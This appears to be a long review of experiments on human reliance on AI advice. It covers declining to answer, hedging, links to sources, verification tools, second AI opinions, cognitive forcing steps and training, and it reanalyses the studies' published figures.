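These participants would have done better without the AI, so making them distrust it could hardly hurt them. If an AI corrects more errors than it causes, the same warning might prevent more helpful changes of mind than harmful ones. It is also unclear whether stressing errors has an advantage. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which telling people about an AI's accuracy made them less likely to accept its recommendations, but it made no difference whether the wording was "20% error" or "80% accuracy".

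### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer can't talk anyone out of a correct belief. Suppose the AI in the 1,000-question example withheld 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and the person still switched to the AI's answer in half of the remaining disagreements. The person would make about 7 harmful reversals and 122 helpful ones, and end with about 815 right answers. This result is slightly better than if the AI had hedged the same answers, because a hedge is easier to ignore than a missing answer.

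A model that declines to answer could also help people who don't already have an answer. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to a model that almost always answered wrongly nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses. If the model had declined, most people who didn't know the answer would probably have stayed unsure instead of adopting a false one.

But declining may also change how people treat the advice they do get. The personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, from October 2026, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions each. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. For some participants, the AI showed "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers had told these people that the AI would give recommendations only when it judged its input to be useful, but they picked the two decisions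 at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Financial expertise, by people's own rating | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among people who rated themselves lower could be due to chance. Among self-rated experts, having the AI decline to answer seems to have kept them from losing interest in its advice. When their first choice was poor, the two groups of experts accepted advice about equally often before one group's AI first declined (61% and 57%). Afterwards, experts whose AI had declined accepted advice 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose AI had kept advising. The first group also made more good final choices, although that analysis was exploratory.

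Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, which fits the researchers' explanation that constant advice tires experts. But by the paper's estimate, the lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, leaving most of it unexplained. People's opinion of their skill, rather than their actual skill, predicted who responded this way.

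All of the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not hurt. The experiment recorded initial judgments, but it could not show advice changing a correct judgment to a wrong one. If a real system declines to answer when it is unsure, its remaining advice should be better, and experts who accept more of it will usually benefit. However, the remaining mistakes will be ones the model made with high confidence, and experts may be less likely to resist them.

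### How often current models guess

Developers mostly optimise AI systems to respond every time, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out, even when a response is unlikely to be correct. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the result with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The firm published the first of these figures in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*:

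| Model | Guessed when it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These differences would matter a lot to users. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the rest wrongly instead of declining, about 28% of the answers it gives will be wrong, compared with fewer than 3% for the second if it does so on only 4% of the rest.

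A model can have a low guessing rate without being useful, just as a person can have a high RSR without being good at judging advice. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. It is a very small model that probably can't answer most of the test and declines almost all of those questions. The most accurate model listed there, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. It scored 43 on the firm's combined index, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the model was wrong on about 24% of the questions and declined only about 9%.

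The questions are hard, so these rates don't show how often the models guess in everyday use. To decline, a model only has to recognise that it may be wrong, while a model that hedges has to express the right amount of doubt. The Gemini figures show that current models can often recognise when they may be wrong, but don't measure how accurately they express their doubt.

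## Showing sources and disagreement

A hedge or a refusal protects a correct belief only if the model can tell that it may be wrong. An interface can also give people something to set against the model's answer, so that they can catch errors the model has missed. Suppose someone correctly believes that Rome is further north than New York, and a chatbot answers "New York". Four additions might help, and each provides different evidence:

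| What the interface adds | What the person gains |
|---|---|
| A link to a table of latitudes | The latitudes themselves, if the person opens the link |
| A notice that the chatbot's sources conflict | A sign that at least one source is wrong, but not which |
| A second model's answer | Another verdict, worth little if both models make the same mistakes |
| "You said Rome. I disagree, because New York gets more snow" | A reason that the person can check |

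### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared all the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They varied whether people saw an explanation, three links, both or neither.

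| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links helped people tell the two apart, because people agreed with fewer wrong answers and, if anything, more right ones. Some of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

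Links alone protected people best when Theta was wrong, but links with an explanation helped them most when it was right. On these figures, showing both leads to more correct final answers than showing links alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would get about 74% right with both and 69% with links alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time links appeared. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and about 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, but people who opened one still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time when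 Theta was wrong.

Links also made people more confident. After a wrong answer with no explanation, average confidence was 5.4 out of 7 with links and 4.9 without. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. This effect would be a bigger problem if the links didn't support the answer.

Kim and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's. Most people would not have known the answers, so the experiment measures overreliance and provides little evidence of how often links keep someone from abandoning a correct belief.

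Participants in that experiment could not search the web for themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any source they liked while answering six multiple-choice questions, and recorded the pages they opened. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from the chatbot's own links.

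Opening more ordinary web pages had no measurable link with accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which web pages gave conflicting or partly correct answers, and these had also confused chatbots. A page that lists both cities' latitudes can settle whether Rome is further north than New York, but a search on a harder question may find the same mistake the chatbot made.

Half of the participants used a chatbot that wrote warmly, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!". Yazan and colleagues report that warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers. The estimate for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree in general, without making errors harder to spot.

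### A button that checks the answer

A verification tool saves the user from having to find a source. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested several versions with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

People rated the assistant as more credible when its style was more conversational. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click to continue and others could ignore. Another group had no verification feature.

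*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release (McVerry, 2026), reports that nearly half of the participants who were given a verification tool used it. That is much more checking than in the experiment with Theta, where people opened a link about a quarter of the time. But these participants answered only one prompt, and people may check less when they use a chatbot all day. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the warning icon was not enough to lower it.

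Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the information, not whether people's beliefs changed. The assistant was always wrong, so the experiment also cannot show whether the button would restore trust in a correct answer or just make people suspicious of everything they check.

### When sources conflict

A notice that sources conflict could prompt people to check the answers that most need it. The more often sources also conflict when the chatbot is right, the less well this works. If they conflict equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, a bare notice will be no more useful than a randomly placed hedge. A more detailed notice could show that an encyclopedia places Rome further north and a forum post places New York further north, so readers could judge the sources as well as the answer.

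In the experiment with Theta, 45 people wrote that they had gone against its answer when the linked pages contradicted it, but they had to find the contradiction themselves. Kim and colleagues did not test a notice pointing it out, and they list conflicting sources as a topic for future research. Their experiment and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show how people respond to two other kinds of conflict, both within an AI's own output.

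Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions helped some readers, as contradictions did in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, but most people still accepted the answer. Only three questions had such explanations, so other features of those questions could account for part of the difference.

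*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested conflict more directly by splitting an AI's advice by type of input. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on specifications such as mileage, and some saw explanations.

Compared with the overall verdict alone, the fullest display raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed the AI more often without getting noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was right on 75% of the cars. By the break-even calculation used for the medical experiments, the fullest display would help whenever the AI was right more than about 47% of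 the time.

The split verdicts had this effect only when they agreed with each other. The next table combines people who saw explanations with those who did not:

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, but people couldn't see this | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed, and people could see this | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted, but people couldn't see this | 68.8% | 46.2% |
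| Verdicts conflicted, and people could see this | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the separate verdicts agree made people miss more errors, but seeing them conflict had almost no effect. Agreement didn't make the overall verdict more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants didn't know that, and outside an experiment, agreement may well be a sign that an answer is right.

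People may have ignored the conflicts because nothing on the screen explained what a conflict meant. Each explanation supported a single verdict, and none covered why the two differed. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and saying what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability, but they tested neither idea. The experiment recorded only final decisions, so it can't show how many people abandoned a correct judgment of a car's price.

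### A second model's answer

A second opinion can expose a mistake, but it can also make people doubt a correct answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of 20 reviews correctly. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some people always saw a second opinion as well.

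The second verdicts made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not improve in either experiment, and for two of the displays in the second experiment it was lower than without a second opinion. Two-sided explanations had a similar drawback in fact-checking. All the second verdicts came from people, but the researchers told some participants that they came from another AI, which made no measurable difference.

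The quality of the second opinions explains some of this. In one group, they agreed with the AI only 30% of the time. Since the AI was right about 75% of the reviews and there were only two possible answers, these second opinions could have been right at most 55% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they would often have been wrong.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often than similar people who had no second opinions, and they followed correct advice no less often. But this happened only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another view may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

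With more than two advisers, a single dissenter can reduce overreliance. *More Isn't Always Better* found that people were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one, but that a panel of five brought no further benefit. Unanimous panels put strong pressure on people to conform and led to overreliance, which eased when a minority of the panel disagreed.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

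The value of a second AI's agreement depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Take the earlier 1,000 two-option questions, where the person is right 70% of the time, and add a second AI that is also right 90% of the time. The person's errors are again independent of the AIs'. The table counts the questions on which both AIs contradict the person:

| Share of the first AI's errors that the second repeats | Both AIs contradict the person | Person right | AIs right |
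|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 250 | 7 | 97% |
| 60% | 300 | 42 | 86% |
| 100% | 340 | 70 | 79% |

If the two AIs make errors independently, they will rarely both be wrong on the same question, so a person who chose a different answer should nearly always switch when the AIs agree. If the second AI repeats every error of the first, the chance that they are right is still 79%, the same as with one AI. Someone who treats this agreement as independent confirmation will give up correct answers with too much confidence.

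Models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text or because their searches found the same misleading page. Asking one model several times can be worse, since each reply may reflect the same gap in its knowledge. The two verdicts on used cars came from separate requests to GPT-5.1, so participants who were reassured when the verdicts agreed were not seeing independent assessments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites research in which people treated agreement between connected sources as independent support even after being told to count only independent support.

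The web search experiment by Yazan and colleagues may show the same problem. People who consulted more AI sources besides the experiment's chatbot were more accurate overall, but when that chatbot was wrong, the link was weak and could be due to chance. The researchers had picked questions that chatbots tended to get wrong, so a second chatbot may often have repeated the error.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

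The quiz experiment by Gor and colleagues involved 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, and 16 AI systems that competitors had built with different designs and underlying models. On the questions relevant here, the experiment recorded the answer a team agreed on, then showed the team answers from two of the systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players could discuss these before giving a final answer.

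With this help, the teams went from 42.8% correct on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers, while a randomly picked AI adviser was right 59.4% of the time. Teams changed their answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs differed, even if one of them was right.

According to the paper's main text, the 1.7% rate at which the AIs misled teams that had been right at first rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. The appendix does not support that:

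| AI answers | Team right at first | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 666 | 1.7% |
| The two AIs agreed with each other | 421 | 0.0% |
| The two AIs differed | 245 | 4.5% |
| Neither AI backed the team (apparently) | 62 | 12.9% |

The last row overlaps with the two above it and is probably the source of the figure of over 10%. These percentages work out to 11 harmful reversals, all of which happened when the AIs gave different answers. In eight cases, neither AI seems to have backed the team. The counts are not fully reliable, because the appendix covers more answers than the 1,440 the paper says it analysed. But there is no sign in them that it was especially dangerous for these teams when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

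Even the 12.9% is low compared with most of the experiments on individuals. This may be because the players knew the subject, had settled on an answer together and could argue about the AIs' reasons. They also had two AIs to compare, which might have stopped them from trusting either too much. The experiment had no group with a single AI, so it can't separate these explanations.

Having two AIs did more visible harm when the team started out wrong. In 31 cases, one AI backed the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the teams missed the correction 64.5% of the time. In the other 967 cases where a correction was available, they missed it 2.0% of the time, so about half of all missed corrections came from those 31 cases. If a user's mistake is common, a second model may repeat it and give the user a reason to ignore the model that is right.

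The teams got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. The paper reports that how often they picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The AIs' confidence scores were little help because scores from different systems were not comparable.

### Stating the disagreement and the reason

An AI that has the user's answer can say that it disagrees and explain why. Stating the disagreement may help the user notice it, but only the explanation can add evidence beyond the AI's answer.

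The experiment by Jones and colleagues is the closest test among the earlier ones. Compared with a hint alone, conversation increased helpful reversals far more than harmful ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another experiment in which people and an AI gave opinions on separate aspects of a decision and then discussed their differences. People relied on the AI more appropriately than when they received conventional explanations.

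The reason an AI gives has to be one people can check. One quiz team initially gave the same wrong answer as an AI that was 95% confident. The other AI was only 80% confident in a different answer, but its explanation cited the text of the question. A player said they trusted that citation more, and the team switched to the right answer.

People can also be drawn to explanations that only look well supported. Gor and colleagues compared the features of explanations that the teams chose with those of explanations for right answers. Quotation marks and wording similar to the question were among the best predictors of what teams chose, but were weak signs that an answer was right. Showing an understanding of the question was a better sign of a right answer, but did little to predict the teams' choices. Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature among the best predictors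 of both.

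## Changing when and how advice is given

Links and second opinions give people more text, which many of them don't read. Another approach is to change what people have to do before they can see or accept the advice. If a user asks which of two cities is further north, a chatbot could ask for the user's own guess before answering, make the user wait, or give both latitudes and let the user compare them. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing*. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgments before a diagnosis.

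### Button, first answer or delay

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the photos and missed it in the rest.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, choose an answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle column is estimated from the other two using the AI's 75% accuracy.

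| | All photos | AI right (estimate) | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing step | 57% | 67% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people accepted the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 48% of the time if they faced a forcing step. Even with forcing, people gave at least 22 fewer right answers in every 100 when the advice was wrong than when they had no AI. Forcing also seems to have reduced right answers by about five in every 100 when the AI was right. On these figures, a forcing step improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The simulated AI's accuracy was close to that level, so forcing made almost no difference overall.

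The three forcing steps did not differ measurably, but they may work for different reasons. Someone who never clicks the button can't be misled by the suggestion behind it, but hasn't necessarily thought any harder. The delay has the most obvious drawback, since it can add as much as six and a half minutes to a block of 13 photos.

People found the forcing designs more complex. On average, they rated these designs only slightly lower on trust and preference, and those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, though, people did best against wrong suggestions when they trusted and liked the design least. A company that picks its interface by user ratings could therefore choose one that misleads people more.

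Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy hard thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly benefited high scorers, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by 21 points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. The gap was clearer only when people also had to choose the best replacement. Success then rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones, while low scorers did not.

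The whole session took about 15 minutes. Someone who used such a system every day might learn to click through the first answer or look away during the delay.

### Answering first

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) point out in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that any experiment that records an initial judgment already includes a forcing step.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a version that interrupts people less. In one experiment, 86 participants judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photos. For others, participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer.

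The published percentages let us reconstruct what happened when people answered first. They were right about 88% of the time before any advice, and the AI contradicted them on about 15% of pairs. They accepted 59% of its corrections (a RAIR of 0.59) and kept 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (an RSR of 0.84). These two rates sum to 1.43, which suggests that people were good at telling right advice from wrong. Per 100 judgments, there were about 5.8 helpful reversals and 0.9 harmful ones.

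Yet final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the advice appeared at once, a difference that could be due to chance. The two procedures led to different errors:

| | Wrong answers when the AI was right | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 6% | 28% |
| Own answer first, advice only on disagreement | 4% | 38% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. The table's results suggest the opposite for this experiment. Across all judgments, people who answered first made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. The researchers instead compared how often people agreed with the advice they saw. People who answered first saw advice only when it contradicted them, so they naturally agreed with it less.

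Most of the errors in the bottom right of the table were mistakes people had already made on their own, not reversals. This happened in about 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the system gave no advice in those cases because there was no disagreement to report. The figures for wrong verdicts are also uncertain, because each participant saw only three of them under each procedure.

This took little extra effort, since people had to decide twice on only about 15% of pairs. The experiment did not test whether they would keep giving careful first answers over weeks of work once they knew the AI would flag any disagreement.

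### Asking for advice

If people see advice only when they ask for it, a wrong answer can't reach someone who doesn't feel they need help. In a large randomised experiment, Nair, Gressel and colleagues (*To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, 2025) found that people who got AI help only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled than people who got it unasked. The researchers point out that many AI products instead complete a user's text without being asked.

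Being misled less often is a clear gain only if people don't also miss more good advice. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 80 people match faces. The AI's verdict was either always visible or shown only when people pressed a key. When they had to press the key, people did so on 27% of pairs.

When the AI was right, people did slightly better if its verdict was always visible. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask for the verdict, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People who asked for the verdict tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they couldn't decide. Having to ask therefore protected people mainly on the pairs where they chose not to.

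That protection largely disappears when people ask for advice most of the time. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants requested advice on most questions, and it lowered their accuracy nearly as much as it did for people who saw it automatically.

An AI could also give advice only when it is likely to help the decision maker. Noti and Chen (2022) built such a system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In a large experiment, it improved decisions more than systems that gave advice in a fixed way. It also helped people learn, so selective advice need not leave them dependent on the system. But like a model that declines to answer, such a system works only if it can predict when its advice will help.

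### Working out the answer from a hint

An AI can also give its reasoning and leave the user to draw the conclusion. Bo and colleagues compared this "implicit answer" with two lighter changes in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each initial answer, they saw GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and answered again.

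One group saw plain advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with the words the model was unsure of highlighted. The last group saw an argument that never named its answer, or a calculation without its final step. For the jars, "good" advice means advice closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and the table counts any move towards the advice.

| | Law: followed right advice | Law: followed wrong advice | Jars: moved towards good advice | Jars: moved towards bad advice |
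|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The implicit answer cut reliance on bad advice by 19 points on the law questions and 28 on the jars. On the jars, it also reduced moves towards good advice by 24 points, so it mostly made people ignore the AI on that task. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. On the law questions, the eight-point drop in following good advice could be due to chance.

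The reminder seems to work best on the law questions, where people followed wrong advice less often and, if anything, followed right advice more often. This is surprising, given how weak general warnings have been elsewhere. Bo and colleagues tested the balance between following good and bad advice in twelve comparisons, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04). One result that strong among twelve could easily arise by chance.

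None of the changes measurably improved final accuracy on either task. One reason is that people could reject wrong advice and still be wrong. Only 36% of first answers to the law questions were right, and people who kept their own wrong answer instead of switching to the AI's wrong answer also counted as resisting wrong advice.

The reminder added little time. For the jars, the implicit answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. Highlighting also took longer, and people rated that advice as less accurate and less helpful. The experiment lasted about ten minutes, and the researchers expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as people get used to it.

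A larger experiment gives a better idea of the downside of withholding answers. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, gave 3,793 people in the UK and the US questions designed to expose common biases. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to send a message, but their chatbot encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

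| | Median time | Finished the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 min 59 s | 94% |
| Chatbot optional | 7 min 20 s | 83% |
| Chatbot required | 9 min 49 s | 70% |
| Chatbot required, no direct answers | 9 min 48 s | 65% |

Most of the extra time came from requiring people to use the chatbot, which included waiting up to ten seconds for each reply. Withholding answers added no time, but it meant people missed some good advice. One question asked people to imagine being a taxi driver who takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Without AI, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time if the better one had happened to make them late. Requiring people to use a chatbot that gave answers cut this gap to 10 points, which was significantly smaller than the gap with the chatbot that only encouraged reflection.

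BIT did not plant wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether the reflective chatbot would have prevented harmful reversals. The high dropout also makes the groups harder to compare. At the end, everyone answered two similar questions without AI, and earlier use of a chatbot made no measurable difference, so if the reflective chatbot taught people to think more carefully, the experiment did not detect that effect even within the same session.

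Hints may work better than instructions when one decision leads into the next. In an experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, an AI either told players of a game what to do or only alerted them to an important moment. Alerts improved the immediate move less than instructions did, but led to stronger play in the moves that followed. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the instructions "without calculating".

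### Questioning an AI's plan

When an AI writes a report or an essay, the user may have no single answer to give first. Some systems show a plan before they start, which the user can question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps for such plans with 214 people, who each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans and carried it over into the drafts.

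One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it showed that the person had noticed the error.

People accepted faulty work least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the "what if" question. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither differed significantly from the group with no forcing step. The paper's main results therefore don't fully support its conclusion that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumptions question didn't appear to make people reject more good work, since that group also rejected sound drafts least often, though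 that difference could be due to chance.

A further analysis in the appendix shows the opposite, with the assumptions group the least accurate. The researchers probably swapped the codes for right and wrong, because the same analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. Reversing the coding would strengthen the case for asking about assumptions. However, the tests in the appendix conflict on whether that group differed from the group with no forcing step.

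The forcing steps did not measurably raise people's overall mental load. People who answered both kinds of question rated the questions as more helpful than people who answered either kind alone, but did not catch measurably more errors. Ghosh and colleagues ran sessions of about an hour, longer than most of these experiments but too short to show whether people would eventually click through the questions out of habit.

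Participants had no plan of their own to give up, so these results concern overreliance rather than harmful reversals. In ordinary use, someone who already knows how to organise a report might use the question about assumptions to defend their own plan against the AI's.

### Training people to judge themselves

Training takes time once instead of at every decision. In an experiment with 249 participants, He and colleagues found that people who overrated their performance on logic questions relied less on the AI. They tested a tutorial that aimed to correct people's view of their own ability by giving them the right answers to practice questions and explaining why their own choices were wrong.

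After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and got fewer answers right. The researchers suspect that this second group felt superior to the AI after learning how well they had done. The overall improvement could be due to chance, which fits Liu's reanalysis of the same data.

Correcting overconfidence can also increase harmful reversals. People who learn from a tutorial that they are often wrong still don't know which of their answers are wrong, so they may doubt the right ones as well. Jones and colleagues estimated that less confident people gave up many more of their right answers but corrected only slightly more of their wrong ones.

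Suppose a tutorial lowered someone's confidence from 90% to 50% on every question, and the person then behaved in line with those estimates. In the 1,000-question example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, the tutorial would add about 15 harmful reversals and 16 helpful ones. If the AI were right only 80% of the time, it would add about 31 harmful reversals and 14 helpful ones. Confidence wasn't assigned at random, so these numbers only illustrate the risk. A tutorial would do better if it lowered people's confidence mainly on the kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

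Training can also teach people where the AI fails. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues gave people a brief lesson explaining that a model may perform differently on different data. The lesson reduced overreliance on the model in cases unlike those it had learned from. Such a lesson gives people a reason to doubt particular answers without doubting themselves in general. More training is not always enough, though. Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors still lowered the scores of physicians trained in AI.
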